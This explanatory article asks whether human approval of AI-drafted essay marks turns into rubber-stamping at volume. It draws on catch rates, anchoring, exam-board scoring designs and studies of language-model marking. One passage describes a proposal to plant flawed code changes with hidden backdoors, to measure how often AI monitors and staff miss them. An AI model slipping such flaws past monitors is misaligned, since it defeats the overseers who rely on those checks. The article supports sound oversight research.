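# Does human sign-off on AI-generated feedback become rubber-stamping at volume?

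## What is human sign-off, and when is it a rubber stamp?

Human sign-off is a person's approval of an AI output before it takes effect. Schools ask for it on AI-drafted marks and essay comments, clinics on AI-drafted notes, and public agencies on AI-recommended decisions. Sign-off should be a check in which someone who knows the subject reads the draft, corrects any errors and takes responsibility for the result. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without a check that could have changed the result.

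An English teacher might have 150 essays to return, each with an AI-generated mark and comment awaiting approval. Reviewing them would take seven and a half hours at three minutes an essay, or 50 minutes at 20 seconds an essay. A stack of that size is realistic. ASCD's *Teaching Students to Use AI for Writing Feedback* (2026), an English teacher's article for a US educators' association, puts the load at up to 150 pieces of writing, with an assumed ten minutes of feedback for each. Another teacher, who writes the newsletter The Broken Copier, logged 25.75 hours on 150 essays without AI drafts, or just over ten minutes each.

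So even the slow review saves about 18 hours, and the fast one saves nearly 25. But at an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read only about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is enough time for the AI's comment but far too little for the essay. The school's records would show 150 approvals after either review.

Sign-off is one narrow form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. It judges effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a person's mere presence is not enough. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants worked through a marking case in which university exam rules require a person to check an automated grader's corrections. An engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for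 Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes AI grading as a first pass and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That statement would be true whether the teacher spent three minutes or 20 seconds on each essay, so it establishes that sign-off happens but not how thorough the review is.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes meaningful involvement from rubber-stamping in *Meaningful human involvement*. Under its test, a person is meaningfully involved if they can really influence a decision before it applies and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the automated result without considering whether it was appropriate is a rubber stamp. In the ICO's hiring example, a manager reads the applications that the software rated green, but glances at the red ones and rejects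 them. The manager has reviewed some candidates and rubber-stamped others. A teacher who reads only the essays near a grade boundary and approves the rest has done the same, so the label applies to each approval rather than to the reviewer.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, similarly distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review, and warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently. Approving a mark without reading it is rubber-stamping even if the mark is correct. If the teacher honestly read a wrong mark and still approved it, that is a missed error instead.

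### Errors, catches and bias

The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. With essays, "wrong" needs a standard, since two competent teachers can differ by a point. One workable standard is independent marking, where each marker works without seeing any other mark, human or machine. A school might count the AI's mark as wrong if it is more than one point from a mark that two independent markers agree on.

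A scoring fault in Massachusetts's state tests shows how much the threshold for an error matters. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a news summary, reports that the fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, just under 0.2%. After a teacher in Lowell noticed a discrepancy, a district official found one essay off by one point, another off by two, and a third that had received zero out of seven but deserved a six. The zero is an error by any standard, but the one-point difference might not be.

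The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer approves unchanged. A teacher who changes three of 150 marks has accepted 98%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects. If ten marks are wrong and a teacher fixes six of them, the catch rate is 60%. In ordinary work nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so researchers measure the catch rate by adding known mistakes, called planted errors. A planted error could be a mark of two on an essay that deserves six, or a comment praising a thesis statement that the essay lacks.

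A reviewer can appear to work normally and still be affected by anchoring, the pull of a number or draft already seen on the judgment that follows. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 9 out of 20 sees the AI's 14 and settles on 12. The teacher may have read every word, and the log will record a correction, even though the mark is still three points higher than the teacher would have given alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports, in summarizing earlier research, that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own.

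Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes this distinction from aviation research, which calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The paper cites a flight-simulator study in which 75% of pilots using a faulty automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In marking, a teacher makes an error of commission by approving praise for "good use of evidence" on an essay that cites none, and an error of omission by overlooking a copied paragraph because the software did not flag it. The paper also separates a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult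 the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and defer to the machine anyway.

They argue that an operator's error can fall outside automation bias if it results from an unreasonable workload. A teacher whose school allows 20 seconds an essay may not have much faith in the software. The approvals are still rubber stamps, and training the teacher to be more sceptical wouldn't give them more time to read each essay.

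### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) reports that teachers sent about 80% of AI-drafted feedback unmodified, and that about half of the teachers never edited any. These figures prove neither that the teachers were rubber-stamping nor that the AI's feedback was good.

An output can pass unchanged in two ways. It was good and the reviewer left it alone, or it was wrong and the reviewer missed it. Write e for the error rate, f for the share of good outputs that the reviewer needlessly changes, and d for the catch rate. Then:

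acceptance = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Suppose that 5% of the AI's marks are wrong and the teacher never changes a correct one, so e = 0.05 and f = 0. A teacher who catches 90% of the errors accepts 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5% of the marks. A teacher who catches 10% is barely checking and accepts 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 99.5%. The difference is four percentage points, or six altered marks across 150 essays.

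The table adds two other reviewers facing the same 150 essays, of which 7.5 on average carry a wrong mark.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (d) | Needless changes (f) | Acceptance rate | Wrong marks approved | Good marks altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0% | 95.5% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cursory | 10% | 0% | 99.5% | 6.75 | 0 |
| Changes marks at random | 4.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 20% | 76.5% | 0.75 | 28.5 |

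The random reviewer has the same acceptance rate as the careful reviewer without reading any essays. The table makes the random reviewer look better than it should, because it assumes that a random change to a wrong mark corrects it. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer reads the essays either. More generally, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, so an auditor should also read individual cases.

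The random reviewer can be identified because d equals f. Someone who doesn't look at an item cannot be more likely to change it when it is wrong. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions on uncertain evidence, builds on comparing d and f. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that simple accuracy measures often mix up how well a person tells two states apart with how ready the person is to say yes. The theory measures the ability to tell the states apart as z(d) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The suspicious reviewer scores about 2.1 and the random one scores zero.

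Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the split by computing acceptance separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, among cases where the person's own judgment differed from the machine's. In their work on testing how well people use AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out that counting only the errors people catch would be a mistake because it rewards indiscriminate suspicion.

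The acceptance rate becomes informative once someone has measured the error rate, e. Rearranging the formula shows that the catch rate cannot exceed (1 − acceptance) ÷ e. A department that accepts 99.5% of marks from software with a 5% error rate is therefore catching at most a tenth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual article on software security, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. For a single stack of essays, that claim is too strong when errors are rare. If errors are independent and the rate is 1%, 150 essays contain no errors about 22% of the time. At 5%, that happens only about once in 2,200 stacks, so it is safe to infer that a marker who overrides nothing is not reviewing.

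### Four meanings of "volume"

More items mean more approved mistakes even if checking is just as good. The expected number of approved mistakes is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of items. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, although nobody has become careless. To show that volume makes checking worse, a study has to show that d falls, and "volume" covers at least four things that might lower it.

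The simplest way that volume can weaken review is by leaving less time per item. If a school doubles the number of essays and the teacher has no extra time, three minutes per essay becomes 90 seconds. An experiment can isolate this effect by giving comparable teachers the same essays with the same planted errors and varying only the time allowed.

A longer unbroken session may weaken review even if the time per essay stays the same. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. To test for this, a researcher could shuffle the essays so that the same planted error comes fifth for some teachers and 140th for others. A lower catch rate later in the stack would suggest fatigue, and recovery after a break would strengthen the case.

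Volume can also mean the number of items reviewed over months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. A teacher who has not marked an essay from scratch since September may be a worse judge of one by June. To show this, a study would need repeated tests with planted errors of equal difficulty, a comparison group that keeps marking unaided, and some unaided marking by the AI users. If the AI users still mark well unaided but catch fewer planted errors, they have kept the skill but stopped applying it. Teachers may also get better at reviewing over a year, as they learn where a particular system tends to make mistakes.

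Reviewers may also stop looking after a long run of correct outputs. At the rate of the Massachusetts fault, a teacher would see one misscored essay in about 536, or one in every three and a half stacks. Mitchell and colleagues report that people lose the ability to engage effectively with systems that rarely need them. To test this, a researcher would hold the time, the session length and the position in the stack constant, and vary only how many correct outputs come before the planted error.

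A teacher who reaches essay 140 in a real stack is hurrying, late in the evening at the end of a term, and has already seen dozens of sound marks. If the teacher catches a smaller share of errors at that point, that would be real evidence of decline but poor evidence of its cause, because all these conditions occur together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists the broader claim, that people who approve items one by one catch a smaller share of errors as volume rises, among its hypotheses still to be tested.

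### What each measure can show

Acceptance rates are easy to collect because approval software can log the decision on every item. They set an upper limit on the catch rate, and a sudden change in them can also be a warning. If acceptance jumps from 90% to 99% while the software and the type of essay stay the same, somebody should find out why.

The time a reviewer spends on an item limits how much they can have read. A teacher who spends twenty seconds on a 700-word essay cannot have read it properly, but spending three minutes doesn't prove that they did, since the page may have been open while they did something else. Falling times can come from practice as easily as from neglect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the decision window with the time a competent reviewer needs, which at least identifies workloads that make checking impossible.

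The size of an edit mostly reflects how much a reviewer wrote, so it can be a poor guide to how much they thought. Changing a zero to a six takes one keystroke and may save a student's result, while a reviewer can spend a hundred words making a comment warmer and leave a wrong mark in place. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, logged several kinds of action separately. Teaching assistants adopted 4,489 suggested comments, most of them from the AI and the rest from past feedback, and modified 806 (18%) afterwards. They also reversed an average of 2.83 of the AI's judgments per essay. The edit count alone would suggest that the assistants changed little, but the reversals suggest that they regularly disagreed with the AI. Neither figure measures how often the assistants were right.

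Only a test with known answers, such as one that uses planted errors, can show what share of errors reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies whose AI agents do much of the work plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that neither AI monitors nor human staff identify. That share measures the monitors and staff together. A flaw that an AI monitor stops never tests the person who would have reviewed it next, so a test of teachers should count only errors that reach them.

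The method has weaknesses. A six changed to a zero is easier to spot than a six changed to a five, so the catch rate depends on which mistakes the researcher chose. Teachers who know about the test may read more closely while it lasts. Planting errors also raises the error rate and breaks up the long runs of correct outputs whose effect the researcher may want to study. Small tests give imprecise estimates for individual teachers. If a teacher catches seven of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. One teacher's stack of essays is too small for a test of that size, but a department can pool its results.

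## How do exam programmes combine machine and human marks?

Exam programmes have used automated essay scoring alongside human markers for more than two decades, but they seldom ask a person to sign off on the machine's mark. In most designs, a person gives the essay their own mark, and software then compares it with the machine's. Programmes differ in whose mark counts and in how they decide which essays need another reader.

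Exam programmes began using machines to mark essays because there were so many to mark. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, reports that the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, alone had more than 1.3 million essays in 2012. The US company ETS runs both the GRE and the TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants.

### The machine as a check on a human mark

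On the GRE, ETS at first used its scoring engine, e-rater, only to check the human markers. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the rule, which works like this:

1. One trained person reads the essay and scores it.
2. E-rater scores the same essay from features that software can count, such as grammar and word usage.
3. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands.
4. If they are not, a second person reads the essay, and the candidate receives the average of the two human scores.

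According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the permitted gap between the human and e-rater scores was half a point on a six-point scale as of 2015. A human score of 4 stood if e-rater gave between 3.5 and 4.5. If e-rater instead gave a 5 and the second reader also gave a 5, the candidate received 4.5.

E-rater's score only determined whether one human reading was enough and never counted toward the result, which limited the damage from the engine's faults. Zhang recounts a 2001 experiment in which an early version gave its top score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Human raters gave the same essay the lowest possible score. ETS later fixed that fault, but under the check rule the top score would have done no harm, because the gap between the machine and human scores would have sent the essay to a second person.

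The rule depends on the first reader working without e-rater's score. A reader who copied it would never trigger a second reading.

### The machine as a second marker

A programme can also combine the machine's score with a human's to produce the final mark. Zhang calls this contributory scoring. The two scores can have equal weight, or one can count for two thirds. If they differ by more than a preset amount, the programme brings in another person.

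Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for moving the GRE to this design. PrepScholar's guide for candidates, *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, says that under the later rule, a candidate gets the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two "closely agree". If they don't, a second person marks the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. ETS confirms in *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* that e-rater still scores the essays, but doesn't say how large a difference triggers the second human marking.

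Contributory scoring lets some of the machine's bias into the final score. If e-rater scores an essay 0.4 points too high and the gap between the machine and human scores stays within the limit, equal weighting raises the final score by 0.2 points and no other reader looks at the essay. Under the check rule, the same error would not affect the final score.

The TOEFL had a similar rule. According to ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), both the AI and a person evaluated every response, and if they disagreed, the response got a second human review. The leaflet does not define disagreement.

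### The machine as main marker

ETS relaunched the TOEFL in January 2026 and changed the scoring. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), its AI engine now scores the writing and speaking sections, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it. TOEFL Resources, a site for test takers, quotes another ETS document, apparently about the same test, in which human raters "review a sample of the machine-scored responses". The quotation doesn't specify whether the raters see the machine's score first, so they could be marking independently or signing off on that score.

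Texas documents its arrangement much more fully. Its STAAR state tests moved to what the state calls hybrid scoring in December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every written answer in English, and at least 25% then go to trained human scorers. Human scorers mark all the answers in Spanish.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from the reading and language arts tests. People scored 28.2% of them, for three reasons:

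| Why the answer went to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% |
| Unusual response or scores | 2.3% |

An answer is "low confidence" when a separate statistical model predicts that the engine's score may not match a human's. These answers often lie on the border between two scores. Unusual answers include those with many words that did not appear in the engine's training data.

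News reports say that people "review" or "double-check" about a quarter of the answers. They score each answer without seeing the engine's score, so they are not signing off on it. The agency says this is to keep the human score independent. The human score then replaces the engine's, however far apart the two are.

The disagreements that send an answer to an expert are between two human markers. A second person marks a quarter of the short answers that go to human scorers, and any difference between the two marks sends the answer to an expert. Two people always mark each essay separately, giving up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions (grammar and spelling). If they differ by more than one point on either, an expert decides.

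Differences between the engine's scores and the human scorers' matter only in aggregate. The agency monitors the engine and the human scorers daily. It told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*, 2026) that if the engine fails to replicate human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers.

This design leaves most answers without a human reader. In spring 2024, the software automatically gave a zero to about 10% of the essays, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or largely copied the passage or question. The random sample can show how often the engine mismarks the other unread answers, but not which ones.

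Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically sent essays to a person for rescoring when the student is within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency (2026) notice to school districts. This rule adds human review where a small error matters most to the student, in addition to the low-confidence routing that picks out the scores most likely to be wrong.

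Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that the human share is still about a quarter as of October 2026. Schools asked for 64,489 reading answers from the spring tests to be rescored, and human scorers raised the scores of more than 13,300, about one in five. The engine had originally set 58% of the raised scores, and people had set 42%.

People had marked only about a quarter of all answers, so human scores were over-represented among those that went up, and the increases don't prove that the engine marks too harshly. Neither percentage is an error rate, and the over-representation doesn't show that the human scorers were worse, because they get the borderline answers and schools choose which scores to challenge.

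### How to measure agreement

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which two markers give the same mark. Adjacent agreement also counts scripts on which the marks differ slightly, usually by one point. Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. It reaches its maximum of 1 even when one marker is always the same amount above the other, so it cannot detect a consistently lenient machine.

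Suppose a teacher and a machine mark five essays out of six:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The correlation is 1 and adjacent agreement is 100%, but exact agreement is zero. The machine has a bias of +1, meaning its marks are one point too high on average. If the pass mark is 4, essay C passes only because the machine marked it.

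Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the paired marks) ÷ (average squared gap expected if the same marks were paired at random)

A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In the example, every squared gap is 1 and the average squared gap under random pairing is 5, so QWK is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. This is above the 0.7 that Texas requires of its engine on essays, even though the machine's mark was one point off on every essay.

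This is why a programme needs a separate test for bias. Texas uses the standardised mean difference, which divides the bias by the spread of the marks, and sets a limit of 0.15 in either direction. The lenient machine fails this test because its standardised mean difference is about 0.63.

On short answers in Texas's spring 2024 random sample, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because 29% of those answers were also used to reprogram or test it.

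On essays, the engine's QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the grade and on whether it was scoring ideas or conventions. Yet its score differed from the human score by more than one point on 7% to 13% of essays, on a six-point scale for ideas and a four-point scale for conventions. An engine with a high QWK can therefore still be more than a point off on about one essay in ten.

### How closely do current language models agree with markers?

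Language models can also be consistently too harsh. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes an ETS test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 13,121 school essays. The model's scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. The raters gave 732 top scores and the model gave three. The result is dated, but newer models show a similar tendency to avoid high marks.

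*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) is a Cambridge-led study of 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the remaining 608.

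| University | Assignments tested | Best model's QWK | Same degree class as the human mark | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.41 | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.33 | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |

(The ranges run across the three models.)

Marks from all three models bunched toward the low 60s. On average, the models gave 11.6 points too many to work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 or above). When staff marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only about three.

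This kind of error is hard to catch at sign-off. If the AI gives a 62 to an essay that deserved a 74, the mark wouldn't stand out in a list of AI marks, so a reviewer would have to read the essay to notice the error.

Adding a second model doesn't help much, because the models make the same mistakes. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were independent. If a programme treated agreement between two of these models as confirmation, it would often confirm a shared error.

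Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between two human markers of comparable work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model reached a rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge, within that range, but the models at the other two universities were near the bottom of it or below it. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the models' errors cannot be separated from the markers'. The models also had no marked examples to work from, whereas Texas trains its engine on human-scored answers to each question, which may explain part of the difference in results.

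AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, found far closer agreement with one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.6. The model graded handwritten midterm exams in computer graphics, worth 20 marks each, for 60 students at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, had already marked a sample of the papers without seeing any AI grades. On the 20 papers AlGhamdi used to measure agreement, the correlation between the human and AI marks was 0.97.

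The AI was still too generous, by 0.68 marks on average. AlGhamdi estimates that about 95% of its totals would fall between 0.7 marks below the human total and 2.0 above. With a pass mark of 10, the average bias would pass a student whom the human marker gave 9.5. Agreement also varied by question type, with a QWK of 0.98 on multiple choice and 0.65 on questions where students had to weigh competing explanations. On two items it was only 0.26 and 0.15, apparently because the AI gave credit for correct definitions that didn't answer the question.

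The exam came with a detailed answer key, which probably explains much of the contrast with the psychology assignments. The figures come from only 20 papers and one human marker, and the two sets of marks are not fully independent. After comparing them, AlGhamdi raised eight human part-marks to match the AI, changed three others for a separate reason and overrode seven of the AI's. The published statistics use the revised marks. Most of these changes brought the two sets closer together, so the original bias was probably somewhat larger than 0.68.

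### Who checks the human markers?

All of these comparisons treat a human mark as the standard, but human markers have faults too. Zhang's list includes severity, leniency, drift over time and a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which the language models also have. Programmes therefore test their markers before and during marking.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes the system behind English tests that about 1.7 million US students took in 2017. To qualify, a marker had to match the expert score on at least seven of ten practice answers. A marker who was more than one point off the expert score on any answer failed the set.

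During marking, the software mixed answers that experts had already scored into each marker's queue, where they looked like any other answer. These made up 5% of the work. Two people independently marked another 15%, and supervisors used both sets of results to decide whose marking to audit.

The 1,329 markers gave 644,670 scores to the pre-scored answers, or about 485 each. That is enough to draw some conclusions about an individual marker, whereas a test with ten planted errors is too small. On a scale from zero to two, markers' scores differed from the expert score by 0.15 points on average. Markers were slightly less accurate on evening shifts than on day shifts, but as a group they did not become more or less accurate as the days passed.

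A pre-scored script is given to a person without its mark, to test whether they can produce the right one. Doing well on this test doesn't guarantee that they would reject a wrong mark they were shown, which is what a planted error tests.

### Marking a script and approving a mark

Independent marking produces two marks, and the gap between them shows how much the markers disagree. The teacher in the anchoring example would have given an essay 9 out of 20 but settled on 12 after seeing the AI's 14. If the teacher had marked the essay before seeing the AI's mark, the record would show a five-point gap, which a third reader could have resolved. Because the teacher saw the AI's mark first, the record shows only a two-point correction.

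The two arrangements also differ in how well they expose a careless marker. A GRE reader who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would soon disagree with e-rater, because many essays deserve a 2 or a 6. Those disagreements would bring in second readers, and the reader's marks on pre-scored scripts would also reveal the problem. A teacher who approves every AI mark unread agrees with the machine 100% of the time, and so would get a perfect score on any of the agreement measures above.

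AlGhamdi marked 35 of the 60 exam papers without seeing the AI's grades. The other 25 students received an AI grade after AlGhamdi had looked over every grade report and spot-checked at least one paper for each type of question. The software had flagged 46 of the 60 reports for review, mainly because it flagged any total within two marks of a grade boundary. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17, that rule covers every total from 8 to 19, so it did little to narrow down which reports AlGhamdi should check.

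Independent marking is expensive because a person has to mark the answer from scratch. Texas uses it for 28% of answers and leaves most of the rest to the engine. With sign-off, a person sees every script at much lower cost, but there is no second mark from which a school could work out how often the machine is wrong.

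## Do markers move toward a machine's mark when they can see it?

Markers move toward a machine's mark when they can see it, though how far depends on the task and on what they believe about the mark. In *Scoring with the computer*, Attali, Lewis and Steier (2013) asked experienced raters to score GRE essays under several conditions, including one in which they could see the automated score. In that condition, their scores were more reliable but also more similar to the machine's.

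That similarity was a drawback, because the experiment was designed to find ways to get human scores that add something distinct. People are paid to read essays largely because automated scoring is limited in evaluating content and other higher-order aspects of writing. An 18-point scale, finer than the usual one, also raised reliability significantly without relying on the machine's score.

### Why more agreement can mean less independence

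Reliability is consistency, for example between two raters who mark the same essay. Suppose two teachers marking independently would give an essay 9 and 13 out of 20. Both see an AI mark of 14 and move halfway toward it, to 11.5 and 13.5, so the gap falls from four points to two. If the AI had given an absurd mark of 4, they would have ended up at 6.5 and 8.5, also two points apart, and their agreement would have improved by the same amount.

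This also distorts the correlation between two markers, which researchers often read as the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences in quality. That reading is correct only if the markers' errors are independent. Suppose half of the variation in each marker's scores is real and half is error, which gives a correlation of 0.5. If both markers then move halfway toward a machine whose marks contain as much error as theirs, the correlation rises to 0.83. The share that reflects real differences rises only to 67%, and the rest of the increase in correlation comes from the machine's error, which both markers now share.

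In this example, the anchored marks are still better than either teacher's own because each combines two readings of the essay, but they are not as good as they look. A school could do slightly better by collecting all three marks independently and averaging them.

Markers' independence matters most where they notice things the machine misses. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) found that two human readers usually agreed with each other only slightly better than with the machine. On GRE argument essays, however, the correlation between two readers was 0.19 higher than between a reader and the machine. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite later research in which e-rater overvalued organisation and development compared with human raters, and occasionally undervalued content. A rater who moves toward e-rater's score on such an essay gives up some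 of the judgment the programme needed from a person.

### What did Greek teachers do with a wrong mark?

The most direct evidence from classroom teachers comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. A randomly chosen half of the teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, and the other half read that it came from an AI grading system.

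The researchers also randomised whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient. A checklist labelled each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, and the fair mark was 8 with four parts correct or 2 with one part correct. Teachers entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark in either direction.

| Error in the suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
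|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have had a gap of 3. On the harsh error, the average gap was 54% smaller than 3 with a human label and 47% smaller with an AI label. On the lenient error, it was only 36% smaller with a human label and 40% smaller with an AI label. Those are poor results for a question whose answer was in effect printed on the page.

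The averages don't show how many teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.584 could mean that every teacher noticed the mark was wrong but corrected it by too little, giving about 6.4, or that 53% approved the wrong mark of 5 unchanged while the others gave an 8.

On the harsh error, Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label. They divide the adjusted difference of 0.300 by the human-label gap, adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. Either way, the AI label lowered the student's mark by a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale, and most of the gap was also there under the human label.

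The researchers detected no difference between the labels on the lenient error, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one on the harsh error. When they analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient errors, which is some evidence for the asymmetry.

Teachers corrected generous marks poorly, although Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that they returned the inflated grade to its fair level. Their marks were still 1.8 points from that level on average when the inflated grade was labelled as AI, and 1.9 when it was labelled as human. They did equally badly with both labels, and the gaps were larger than for the harsh error.

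### Was it the mark or the label?

The experiment provides evidence that teachers anchored on the suggested mark regardless of who supplied it, and that an AI label made them more likely to leave a harsh mark uncorrected. The evidence for these two claims is not equally strong.

The claim about the label is better supported because the researchers assigned the labels at random and everything else on the page was the same. Teachers who tend to mark harshly or misread the checklist should be about equally common in both groups.

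Goulas and colleagues interpret the distribution of grades as strong anchoring, and that is the most likely explanation. But no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the suggested 5. Human markers also tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so a teacher might give a 7 to work that deserves an 8 and a 3 to work that deserves a 2 even without a suggestion. Others might give credit for effort, or disagree that each part is worth exactly two points.

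Two later trials include such a group. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers and have each mark several pieces of work. For each piece, the teacher would get no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some suggestions would be right and others wrong, so the trial could show whether teachers tell them apart. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but as of December 2026 it has no published results.

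*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a larger planned trial with 3,000 teachers and real handwritten scripts. A third would mark without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would have an assistant that the researchers set up to be either fair or systematically harsh. This would test whether a consistently harsh assistant lowers marks compared with no assistant. The trial's registry entry gives an end date of July 2026 and no results.

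### Why would an AI label make a harsh mark stick?

General trust in AI doesn't seem to be the reason. On a scale from −5 to +5, the Greek teachers' average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. Megalokonomou told Dolan that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The label's effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who reported high technological literacy, but not among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees or those who reported lower technological literacy. The differences between these groups are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

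Goulas and colleagues looked for an explanation using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. To estimate the path through ability, for example, the analysis multiplies the label's effect on ability ratings by the relationship between those ratings and the gap.

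On the harsh error, the path through ability accounted for 0.218 points, or 73% of the label's total effect of 0.300. The path through responsibility accounted for 0.143, or nearly half. The shares add up to more than 100% because a teacher who thinks a grader is able is also likely to think it responsible. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence and so left more of the low mark in place.

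The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. Teachers rated the grader after they had decided on a mark, so a teacher who had just left a 5 in place might have rated the grader's ability highly to justify that decision. The researchers call the analysis suggestive rather than causal.

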